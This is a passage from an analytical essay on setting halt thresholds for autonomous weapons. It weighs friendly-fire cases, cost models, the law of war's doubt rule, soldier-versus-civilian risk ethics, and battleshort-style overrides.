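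Seven months later there was still no official public explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the jets as friendly-fire losses but gives no cause. Valduga wrote in late September that public information had not fully explained the misidentification (*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026).

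Unofficial accounts blame a pilot rather than a missile battery for shooting down the US F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was probably responsible. The Wall Street Journal reported the same, citing three people who knew of the initial reports. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed the Journal's story but warned that TWZ could not confirm it. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, also citing the Journal, adds that a single pilot may have shot down all three jets. Investigators were checking whether the jets' electronic identification worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned routes, and whether the two sides could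 communicate.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence should first check for a friendly identification code and, if there is none, identify the aircraft by sight. A missing code alone does not justify firing, he said, because the aircraft must also show hostile intent. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, either this procedure failed three times or he did not follow it. Either would weaken the assumption that a person will recognise a friendly aircraft 80% of the time, especially under pressure.

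There was plenty of pressure, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait the day before. An Army review, described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), found that radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes earlier, after an "all clear". The review concluded that the Army had made every effort to protect them, but some soldiers' sworn statements contradict this. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* describes air defenders' fear in this position that if they hesitate over a real attack, the enemy will succeed. NDTV assumed that ground-based missiles had hit the jets, and later reports have cast doubt on that, but a fighter pilot would have the same fear.

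The incident gives some idea of the harm done by firing at the wrong target. The victims were an ally's aircrew, and they all survived. JNS, a news agency, adjusted the Air Force's unit price for inflation and put the loss of the three jets at about $120 million, while New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) put it at nearly $250 million. The mistake did not lead to fighting between the two countries. Kuwait acknowledged it quickly, and the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said the same day that hostile fire had not caused the losses. Meanwhile, social media accounts that NDTV thought were probably run from Iran claimed that Iranian missiles had shot down the jets. Between two hostile states, a false claim like that might be harder to correct in time.

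No source reports that the weapon had a halt trigger, so the shootdown does not show one failing. New Lines drew its lessons about AI three days later. If a human pilot fired, the case is weak evidence about automated weapons.

### The drone attack on Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, while most of its 350 troops slept. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70. The next day two anonymous officials told the Associated Press that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time, and that as a result nobody had tried to shoot it down. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, presented this account as preliminary.

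The Army's investigation did not uphold that account, as far as its published findings go. The military's initial assessment, which the Washington Post reported and UAS Vision reposted, had found that US forces probably never detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low. The Post later obtained a copy of the full investigation, which changed that finding. According to the Post's summary in Stars and Stripes (2025), the radar screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south at 5:31 a.m., but the night crew and a powerful camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. The explosion came at 5:35. The investigation blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft".

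The friendly drone appears to have distracted the crew, who did not mistake the attacker for a friendly drone. They told investigators that they hadn't seen the attacker on their screens, and described two other objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with the friendly drone's landing. Some doubt remains, because the Army withheld more than half of the report's 4,500 pages and redacted much of the rest.

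Tower 22 wasn't a false halt either. No weapon had begun an engagement, and the base had nothing that could shoot a drone down, only electronic systems to disable or divert them. Four months earlier, the Army had refused the base a suitable air-defence system because it had only one available and needed it for training. Tower 22 does show what can happen when a real attack meets no effective response, which is the third term in the cost of a false halt.

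The case also suggests an easy way to reduce that harm. In four minutes the crew could have told people to take cover, even without a weapon to fire. The investigation found confusion about who was responsible for what, and a crew that "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". A halted weapon could avoid some of this if its fallback state included sounding the alarm. Even when a target is too uncertain to fire on, it can still justify waking people. False alarms would disrupt sleep and eventually reduce trust, but that is a small harm compared with the lives a warning might save.

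A second layer of defence could also have helped. Some time after the explosion, air defences at another American base, 13 miles away in Syria, shot down a second drone approaching Tower 22. An Army air-defence official later said in Defense Daily's *Army Taking Command And Control, Training, And Education Lessons* that the attack had shown layered defence to be "critical", and that its systems must be able to work together.

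Even if the first reports had been right, a halt trigger would not have helped. A crew or machine that mistakes an enemy drone for a friendly one is already holding its fire. A halt trigger protects against mistakes that lead to shooting. For mistakes that lead to holding fire, the anomaly score would have to alert someone instead.

### Are missed anomalies always worse?

Many people would say that firing at the wrong target is always worse than holding fire for a few seconds. We can use the parts above to check this for the ship. Suppose a missile hit kills 30 sailors and 90% of declared targets are real attacks. We count every death equally and leave out repetition and escalation for now.

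| Situation | Expected deaths from a false halt | Expected deaths from a missed anomaly | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at 25 km, possible airliner | 0.5 | 11.5 | 23 |
| Detection at 15 km, possible airliner | 5.7 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| The same, with the gun as a second layer | 2.3 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Detection at 25 km, possible friendly jet with two crew | 0.5 | −0.35 | none |

The claim is clearly true in the first row. The two errors are about equally bad in the second, because the ship now loses half of its shots in a halt. At a base rate of 1%, the β rule would then set the threshold so high that the trigger missed about nine anomalies in ten. The negative number in the last row means that halting would lead to more deaths than it prevents even when an anomaly is present, because the ship's fire endangers at most two people and the delay endangers 30.

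So the claim is false as a general rule, although these numbers leave out some of the reasons people believe it. If the same fault would affect three engagements before anyone noticed, the ratio in the second row would rise from 1.1 to 3.3. Escalation is harder to assign to one kind of error, because an attack that gets through can widen a war just as a mistaken shot can. After Tower 22, President Biden promised to retaliate for the three deaths. The US Navy failed to stop an attack on USS Stark in 1987, and USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

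The better argument for the claim is that a halt can be reversed but a missile hit on an airliner cannot. An operator who halts can still fire ten seconds later. This is a good reason to halt when the extra time will bring new information, such as a clear camera image. If the operator has only the same jammed radar to look at, waiting uses up chances to fire without improving the decision. A halt is also reversible only for a limited time. On the ship with the 25-kilometre radar, the last useful launch is about 73 seconds after detection, and from then on the decision not to fire is as final as a shot. A munition with no data link reaches that point as soon as it halts.

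The two errors also tend to hurt different people. A false halt puts the ship's own crew at risk, and they belong to the force that chose the threshold, whereas the victims of a missed anomaly may be airline passengers, who had no say in it, or an ally's pilots. A navy that counts only its own losses will therefore set its trigger to halt too rarely. Whether the law allows a commander to shift risk from sailors to civilians is a separate question from which choice would kill fewer people.

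The division is different for other weapons. Air defences around a city protect civilians, so a false halt there could kill civilians, just as a missed anomaly could. For the munition circling a parked launcher, a false halt may waste only a few minutes' fuel, while a missed anomaly could lead to an attack on a school bus. The claim is closest to true for weapons like that munition, whose targets aren't about to hit anybody.

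### When one fault affects the whole fleet

These calculations treat each weapon separately, but weapons of the same type run the same software. Suppose four launchers defend a base and each, when working, has a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile. With no halts, the missile gets past all four 0.8% of the time. If each launcher falsely halts in 10% of engagements, independently of the others, and stays halted until the missile arrives, the figure rises to 1.9%. If a shared fault makes all four halt together in the same 10% of engagements, it rises to 10.7%. Each launcher's false-halt rate is the same in both cases, so testing launchers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

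Halts do disproportionate harm when they coincide, because if all four launchers stop, none is left to cover for the others. A second layer loses its value as a backup if it runs the same anomaly detector, because it may halt at the same time. The harm from a false halt therefore depends on how many other weapons are likely to halt with it, and a threshold that is right for a single launcher may be too sensitive for a fleet of identical ones.

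Missed anomalies can also coincide. If an update leaves every launcher unable to detect a certain kind of corrupted radar data, each may fire at the wrong object before the first report of a mistake arrives. If the fleet starts one such engagement a minute and its operators take ten minutes to recognise the fault and order a stop, it will make about ten wrong attacks. Mistakes in several places at once would look more like a deliberate campaign than a single mistake would, which makes escalation more likely.

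Kuwait and the Gettysburg are only partial parallels, since the mistakes in each case seem to have come from a single aircraft or ship. Engineers could limit the damage from a shared fault by installing updates on a few weapons first, or by giving neighbouring launchers different anomaly detectors. Different detectors cost more to build and test, and they may still share training data. Commanders could also have a way to halt every weapon at once after a confirmed mistake. That would shorten the ten minutes, but a false report could disarm the whole fleet during an attack.

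## How much doubt does the law of war allow before a weapon must stop?

A threshold that minimises expected deaths may still be unlawful, because the law of war forbids attacks on civilians even when an attack would save more lives than it took. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, negotiated between 1974 and 1977. Under Article 48, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 49 counts violence in defence as an attack, so a ship that fires at an incoming object is attacking it.

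### What the treaty requires

Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for things normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

The rule for objects doesn't quite fit the ship in the earlier example. The ship's operator is unsure whether the target is an airliner at all, while the rule addresses doubt about whether the enemy has put an airliner to military use. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects of uncertain status.

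Article 57 adds a duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on time and equipment. If the operator has 35 seconds and a working camera, firing without the operator's review is hard to justify. If a launch would be too late after two seconds, that review may not be feasible.

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This standard requires more than doubt. The ship's anomaly score of 0.7 made it apparent only that the radar or the camera was wrong, not that the object was an airliner. The duty to suspend would therefore not be enough by itself to require most halts. The case for halting on an anomaly comes mainly from the doubt rule and the duty to verify.

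The duty to suspend an attack also assumes that someone is monitoring it. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025) that these obligations apply to humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. A commander who receives no information after launch cannot learn that the attack should stop, so a munition without a communications link depends on the limits its operators set beforehand.

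These articles apply only partly to the ship. Under Article 49(3), they cover fighting on land, at sea or in the air that may affect civilians on land, and otherwise leave the rules of sea and air warfare as they were. An airliner over open water falls mostly outside them, although Article 57(4) still requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths there. According to Schmitt and Schauss, experts who restated the law of air and missile warfare kept the presumption that a person is a civilian, applying it when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

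### Who has to follow the doubt rule

Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports that 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. These states must follow only customary international law, the rules states generally observe because they believe the law requires it.

The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants is customary law, but the rule that people and objects are presumed civilian in case of doubt is less settled. Schmitt and Schauss think the presumption is customary. They also report that the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law has no separate rule on doubt, and that a group of experts on cyber warfare accepted the presumption for people but could not agree about objects. Britain and France narrowed the presumption when they ratified the treaty,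 declaring that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. Britain's manual applies the presumption to people only when the doubt is "substantial".

The US Defense Department changed its position in 2023. Its 2015 Law of War Manual had denied that customary law presumes civilian status, according to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series. Nasu and Watts, in the same series, quote the department's earlier concern that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians and weaken respect for the law. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, the department's General Counsel, called this a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to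 DoD Law of War Manual*, but added that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government.

The revised manual does not specify how much information commanders need to overcome the presumption. They must have an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military, but in the department's view the law imposes no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". They may consider the time available, the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage, but they may not attack on mere speculation.

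Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, objects in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* that a presumption means little until people know what would rebut it, just as telling a jury to presume innocence has virtually no meaning unless the jurors also know how much proof a conviction needs. Good faith is a weak test because a commander can honestly believe something that no reasonable commander would. Another post in the series asks whether the presumption adds anything to the good-faith standard. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) opposes the change altogether, arguing that it could endanger both groups.

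Software has no beliefs, so the commander must believe that this weapon, with this halt threshold and in this area, will attack only military objectives. If the munition has no communications link, the commander must hold that belief before launch. The weapon's miss rate in testing is part of the evidence for the belief, and a commander who never asked for the figure would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

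American practice may be moving away from the 2023 text. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a group of military lawyers who want to interpret the law more narrowly, so that it does not slow commanders in a very large war. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, refers to future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. The Pentagon has also cut most of the staff who helped commanders avoid harming civilians. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) cites a memo in which the command for the Middle East warned that such cuts would increase the risk of misidentified targets. If the warning is right, the base rate of anomalies will rise, and a threshold based on older data will be too high.

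### How certain must an attacker be?

The diplomats who drafted the doubt rule did not settle how much doubt is allowed. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person is a civilian until his status is "otherwise established", and a Belgian and British proposal to presume it until there were reasonable grounds for supposing he was about to commit a hostile act. Lawyers generally agree that some doubt is tolerable and that speculation is not enough, but they disagree about the cases in between.

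Schmitt and Schauss argue that the required certainty should vary with what is at stake. The more valuable the target, the more doubt an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality, under which an attack is lawful if

value of the desired effect × chance of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × chance of causing it.

The chance of achieving the effect is the product of three terms: the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the weapon destroys it, and how closely the target's destruction is connected to the effect. The chance of causing unintended harm is the chance of misidentification times the chance that the weapon destroys what it hits.

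If the weapon is equally likely to destroy either kind of target, and destroying the right one always has the desired effect, the inequality simplifies to

chance of misidentification < 1 ÷ (1 + harm of hitting a civilian ÷ value of hitting the target).

This is the β rule again, with misidentification in place of an anomaly. If hitting a civilian is ten times as bad as hitting the target is good, the attacker may accept up to a 9% chance of misidentification. The limit rises to 50% if the harm and the benefit are equal, and to 80% if the target is an enemy commander whose death would bring four times as much benefit as hitting a civilian would do harm. If killing that commander had only a 50% chance of disrupting the enemy, because a deputy might take over, the limit would fall to 67%.

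Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the inequality mechanically, and they refuse to name a threshold because nobody can measure the values precisely. The inequality also compares attacking with not attacking, whereas a halt trigger determines whether the weapon attacks now or halts so that a person can be asked first. An attack that satisfies the inequality may still break the duty to verify if the weapon could safely have halted for 20 seconds.

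Adil Haque, a legal philosopher whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarise, argues for a firmer minimum. An attacker must reasonably believe that a person is a lawful target, so the evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be reliable enough to support any belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the danger from sparing the person falls. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they seem about to attack a much larger number of people, he needs only a reasonable belief that they are lawful targets. If they threaten a similar number, he must be reasonably confident, and if they pose no immediate threat, he must be reasonably convinced. Haque's reason is that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill.

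Haque's two conditions correspond roughly to the ship's match score and anomaly score. In his view, a match of 0.96 from a jammed radar would not justify firing on people, however valuable the target, because the radar's evidence can't support a belief either way. In Schmitt and Schauss's view, the jamming would only lower the chance of correct identification, and a valuable enough target could still justify firing.

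An engineer has to enter a number, and any number implies a position in this dispute. Neither view produces one without further choices. "Clearly outweighs" must mean more than 50%, but it could mean 70% or 95%. Corn has suggested borrowing standards from American search-and-seizure law: reasonable suspicion for military personnel and equipment, probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who take part in the fighting. Only the last has a natural numerical meaning, which is more than 50%. Red Cross guidance from 2009 instead calls for the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, taking into account urgency and the harm from a mistake.

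### May an army protect its soldiers at civilians' expense?

British, American and Red Cross texts all let an attacker consider the danger to his own forces, but they don't specify how much it should count. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, give it great weight. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they start from a democratic state's duty to protect its citizens' lives. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, so the state needs overwhelming reasons to endanger him. In their view, the state is also responsible for other people in territory it effectively controls, but not for daily life elsewhere. If terrorists outside that territory fight from among their neighbours, the terrorists are primarily responsible for harm to those neighbours. The army must still try to reduce the harm, with warnings for example, but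 Kasher and Yadlin wrote in a 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books that this effort need not endanger soldiers. They conclude that once the army has made such efforts, it is not justified in exposing its soldiers to further danger for those civilians' sake.

The letter answered *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009), in which the philosophers Margalit and Walzer say that Kasher and Yadlin put the safety of "our" soldiers before that of "their" civilians. They call this view "wrong and dangerous" in a passage quoted in South Jerusalem's *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009). Kasher and Yadlin deny holding it, saying they would protect foreigners in territory that Israel controls. Margalit and Walzer reply that an army never controls the ground it is attacking, or it would not need to attack.

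Margalit and Walzer also argue that warnings aren't enough. In Vietnam, some civilians stayed in areas that American forces had told them to leave, because they were old or sick, were caring for someone who was, or had nowhere to go. An army usually has to put soldiers at risk to find out whether civilians have left. Margalit and Walzer accept that a state has special duties to its own citizens, and in a later exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues they agreed that it doesn't owe foreigners the same health care or schooling. But they argue that when soldiers impose risks on civilians, the civilians' citizenship is irrelevant. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* describes the resulting test, in which a commander should decide how much civilian harm is acceptable as if the people in danger were citizens of his own state.

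Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, adds that the terrorists bear primary but not sole responsibility, and that sparing innocent people is one of the reasons a government can give its soldiers for the risks they take. He also points out that Kasher and Yadlin accept the rule of proportionality, which forbids excessive civilian harm. That rule will sometimes exclude the attack that is safest for the soldiers, so they cannot consistently hold that the acceptable added risk is zero. This seems right, although it shows only that soldiers must accept some risk. Walzer says that philosophers cannot give a precise amount. Kasher and Yadlin ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbour who chose not to leave. Margalit and Walzer don't need to claim that a soldier's life is worth less, because they ask soldiers to accept danger only to reduce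 the danger the soldiers themselves create.

The two positions lead to different decisions for a gun that guards an outpost beside a village. Suppose it detects someone approaching at night and its sensors give conflicting readings. There is a 90% chance that he is an attacker and a 10% chance that he is a villager, whom the operator would recognise in 20 seconds. Firing at once would cause 0.1 expected civilian deaths. Halting adds a 2% chance that an attacker gets close enough to kill three soldiers, or 0.06 expected deaths.

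The gun should halt if all lives count equally, but fire if a soldier's life counts twice as much as a villager's. On Kasher and Yadlin's stated view, it should halt only if halting puts no soldier in additional danger, so here it should fire even if the chance of killing a villager were much higher. Margalit and Walzer would probably want it to halt, since a 2% risk seems to be within what soldiers can accept. The army can also use their test to check its threshold, which is too high if the army would lower it when its own citizens lived in the village.

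Kasher and Yadlin's argument is weaker for the ship. The passengers on an airliner haven't chosen to stay near a terrorist, and the enemy may not be using them as cover. Without those premises, the case for putting the crew's safety ahead of the passengers' depends mostly on the state's special duty to its own citizens.

### Is the setting with the lowest expected cost lawful?

Schmitt and Schauss use the example of a man digging beside a road, who might be burying a bomb. Suppose an autonomous weapon guarding a convoy detects him and there is no time to consult a human. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance he is planting a bomb that would kill ten soldiers, and an 80% chance he is a civilian. The expected toll is 0.8 civilian deaths if the weapon fires and 2 soldiers' deaths if it doesn't. A trigger that minimises expected deaths would therefore let the weapon fire, even though the man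 is probably a civilian.

This is hard to reconcile with Article 50(1), because an 80% chance that he is a civilian is substantial doubt by any ordinary standard. The American manual requires the information to "indicate" a military objective, and here it points to a civilian. Haque's minimum also rules out the attack. Schmitt and Schauss's inequality, applied literally, allows it, unless a 20% chance counts as speculation.

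They defend the comparison of values by analogy with proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify considerable civilian harm. But proportionality concerns people near a target. Article 51(2) separately forbids making civilians themselves the object of attack, with no exception for attacks whose military advantage outweighs the harm. If a valuable target can justify almost any doubt about who it is, the doubt rule adds little to proportionality. So it is probably unlawful to set the threshold only by minimising expected loss.

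A fixed limit on missed anomalies would solve this problem, because a commander could not get around it by declaring the target more valuable. The Neyman–Pearson method could set the highest threshold that meets the limit, and the cost formula could then lower that threshold but never raise it. No treaty contains such a number, but governments have adopted fixed standards as policy. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" about the target, and "near certainty" that no non-combatants would be hurt, for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

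A cap on the miss rate alone does not guarantee that each attack meets the doubt rule. Trumbull imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If it meets 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it attacks 99 of the vehicles and one bus, so the doubt about any one attack is 1%. If it meets 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, about half of its attacks hit buses, so the doubt is about 50%, even though the error rate for buses is still 10%.

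Trumbull proposes flying the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be aboard buses, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools. These remedies reduce the number of buses the drone encounters and the harm it does to them. A legal cap would therefore need both a maximum miss rate and limits on where and when the weapon may operate. Testers can measure a miss rate before deployment, at least for the anomalies they know how to stage, but commanders must estimate what the weapon will encounter.

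### Incoming missiles and human targets

A strict cap on missed anomalies would be a mistake for some missile defences. For the ship that detects objects at 15 kilometres, with a d′ of 2 and an anomaly in 1% of engagements, capping missed anomalies at 5% would mean lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.36. On the invented figures used earlier, this would prevent about 0.013 passenger deaths per engagement, but the extra false halts would cause about 1.1 crew deaths. About 85 sailors would die for each passenger saved, far more than the "some risk" that Walzer asks soldiers to accept.

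The law allows a looser setting here. A missile is a military object by nature, so the only doubt is whether the object is a missile, and its speed and course can often resolve that. No airliner flies at 900 metres per second. An object too fast to leave time for a halt is therefore unlikely to be mistaken for an airliner, provided that the radar measures its speed correctly. A slower object leaves more time to halt and check. It would make sense to vary the caps by speed and distance, with the loosest for fast objects heading straight for the ship.

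Human targets are different because their legal status depends on what they are doing and why. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Even a perfect image of a man digging won't show whether he is planting a bomb or repairing a drain. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) contrasts the relatively empty sky with a street in a war zone, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

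A trigger that looks for faulty or conflicting data can miss a targeting error when the inputs agree. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was near, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he also writes that every input he had pointed the same way, so an anomaly score based on disagreement between those inputs would have been low.

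For weapons that attack people, the trigger would therefore need both a low threshold and a rule that halts the attack whenever a person's status depends on intent. In a populated area, that would be nearly always, so in practice such a weapon should get human approval before every attack there. Where the target poses no immediate threat, the delay usually does little harm, and the duty to verify targets already supports waiting for approval.

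## Should commanders change the sensitivity as the threat rises?

A legal cap on missed anomalies limits how high a commander may set the halt threshold, but leaves a range of lawful settings below that limit. The commander could keep one setting at all times or change it when an attack becomes more likely.

The argument for changing the sensitivity is that a false halt does more harm when an attack is more likely. Suppose the captain of the ship in the earlier example learns of a coming raid. The chance that a declared target is a real attack might triple, and missiles arriving in groups might more than triple the added risk from each delay. A false halt would then do about ten times as much harm, and the ratio of harm from a missed anomaly to harm from a false halt would fall from 100 to 10. At a base rate of 1%, β rises from 0.99 to 9.9 and the best threshold from 1.0 to 2.15. Leaving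 the threshold at 1.0 would cause about 2.4 times as much expected harm as raising it to 2.15.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, made a related argument in August 2025. According to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, he expects drone swarms will soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences and wants systems that can defeat them without involving a person. But he also wants those systems to identify threats accurately, which requires a higher d′, not just a higher threshold on existing sensors.

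### Weapons control status

Armed forces already vary permission to fire. Army Study Guide, a website for American soldiers, lists the three levels of weapons control status for air-defence crews. Under *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly. Tight and free therefore differ mainly in whether the crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft.

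Air-defence warnings describe the threat on a separate scale. White means an attack is improbable, yellow means it is probable, and red means it is imminent or under way. A commander can declare red and still keep weapons tight, which may be wise if friendly jets are returning through the same airspace.

The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without doctrinal authority, summarises the doctrine on who may change the status. The authority belongs to the area air defence commander, who is responsible for air defence across a theatre of war, or to a qualified regional or sector commander. Either may delegate it to the tactical level, within limits that the area commander sets according to the threat and the complexity of the engagements. Crews keep the right of self-defence under every status, but special instructions determine whether this covers defending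 others.

The advisory also describes base defence zones, which extend only as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach. Friendly aircraft follow set procedures to identify themselves and to enter and leave the zone. Weapons free is less dangerous inside such a zone, because a pilot who follows the procedures will probably be identified. A stray airliner, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder, would still be at risk.

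Commanders already adjust weapons to the threat by changing the weapons control status, but that status determines which objects a crew may attack, while a halt trigger determines whether the picture of those objects is reliable enough to act on. The ship could go to weapons free and leave its halt threshold at 1.0. The halt trigger matters more under weapons free, because the crew no longer needs positive evidence that an object is hostile before attacking it.

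### Battleshort

A closer precedent is the battleshort, which stops a machine from shutting itself down in combat. The name comes from the practice of shorting out fuses before a battle. The Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007) defines it as a switch that bypasses the normal interlocks (automatic cut-offs) in equipment essential to a mission. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, from a US Navy training manual, describes a computer that normally turns itself off when it overheats but keeps running when the switch is on. Some models sound a horn to warn the crew.

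*Enclosure Section*, a page from a Navy manual for gas-turbine technicians, describes a similar switch on a ship's engine panel. The guarded "battle override" button lights up when active. A technician normally needs the commanding officer's permission to press it, but the ship's standing orders list events in which the technician may do so without asking. The button overrides shutdowns for low oil pressure, strong vibration, high temperature and certain control failures, but not for a flameout or a power turbine that is spinning too fast.

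Designers have made different choices about which shutdowns an override disables. *Masker Air System* describes another engine control system, whose override disables five of nine automatic shutdowns, including the one for flameout. The Department of Defense's non-binding guidelines recommend leaving cut-offs for catastrophic faults active and fitting both a warning light and an audible alarm.

A halt trigger could have a similar override. In combat, the captain might let the ship keep firing when its radar and camera disagree slightly, but never when the object is transmitting a friendly identification code or flying along a published airline route. Halts for those last two reasons would stay active in battle, as the overspeed shutdown does.

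The comparison with engines supports only a limited override, however. When a captain overrides an oil-pressure shutdown, the danger falls mostly on the ship and its crew, who also benefit if the engine keeps running. Overriding a halt trigger puts much of the danger on airline passengers or an ally's pilots. A captain can reasonably risk wrecking an engine to save the ship, but that doesn't establish how much risk the captain may impose on other people.

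### A munition that changes its threshold in flight

Kish and colleagues, at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, also calculated how much their search munition could gain by changing its target-declaration threshold in flight. In their main example, it searches a rectangular area that contains one real target and, on average, 25 false ones. It is expendable, so it can attack only once.

With the best constant threshold, the munition has a 0.535 probability of attacking the real target, or 0.483 under a cap of 0.2 on false-target attacks. Varying the threshold during the flight improves on this by at most 3.4%. In a second example, with several real targets scattered at random, the gain is at most 3.6%. Kish and colleagues say such gains may not be worth the added complexity.

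Without a cap, the best schedule is for the munition to attack selectively at first and, by the end of its flight, to attack almost anything that could be a target, a tactic called "go for broke". An early attack on a false target uses up a warhead that might have destroyed the real target later, but near the end of the flight there is little reason to save the warhead. The only harm from attacking a false target in the uncapped model is the wasted warhead. Harm to any people inside the bus or house that the munition hits is not included. As the cap tightens, the best schedule gets closer to a constant threshold.

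This is a reason not to copy the uncapped schedule into a halt trigger. The munition would halt least often when it was about to run out of fuel, even though its information about the target was no more reliable than before.

Kish and colleagues' third example supports adjustment more strongly. Intelligence gives the target's approximate position, and the munition searches from there in widening circles. Farther out, a larger share of the objects it encounters are false targets. With a constant threshold and a cap of 0.2, its probability of attacking the real target is only 0.057. Varying the threshold does substantially better, because the munition can in effect switch off its sensor beyond a certain distance.

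Much of that gain comes from correcting a search area that was far too large. Its radius is ten times the standard deviation of the target's estimated position. According to the model's formulas, cutting the radius by four-fifths while keeping the same threshold and cap would raise the chance of attacking the real target to about 0.55. So a planner who chose a sensible search area before launch could get much of the benefit without changing the threshold.

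Rosario (2007) extended this work in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*. For each permitted chance of attacking a false target, he calculated the highest achievable chance of attacking the real one. A curve of these values would help a commander choose a setting, because "a 20% chance of hitting the wrong thing" is easier to judge than a threshold of 1.4.

### Why a higher threat can call for more halts

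Anomalies often become more common in a raid, but the argument for raising the threshold assumed that they stayed as rare as before. An enemy planning an attack may jam radars and launch decoys. Friendly jets take off in a hurry, and some return with damaged transponders. Tired crews make more mistakes when they enter flight routes or align sensors. Kuwaiti forces shot down the three American jets during an Iranian attack.

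If the raid makes a false halt ten times as harmful but raises the base rate from 1% to 10%, the two changes nearly cancel out. β is then 0.9 and the best threshold is 0.95, close to the setting for a quiet patrol. The table shows this case and three others for the ship, with d′ at 2. The last two columns show how much more expected harm each setting causes than the best threshold for those conditions.

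| Conditions | Base rate | Cost ratio | β | Best threshold | Extra harm at 1.0 | Extra harm at 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 1.0 | none | 82% |
| Raid, anomalies still rare | 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 2.15 | 140% | none |
| Raid with jamming | 10% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.95 | under 1% | 91% |
| Jamming without a raid | 10% | 100 | 0.09 | −0.2 | 160% | 750% |

A captain who raises the threshold in every raid will make the right choice in the second row but nearly double the expected harm in the third. If the base rate rose to 20% during the raid, β would fall to 0.4, and the trigger should be more sensitive than on patrol. The last row may describe the tense days before a war, when an enemy jams radars to test them but hasn't attacked. The ship should halt much more readily then, although the captain may feel growing pressure to do the opposite.

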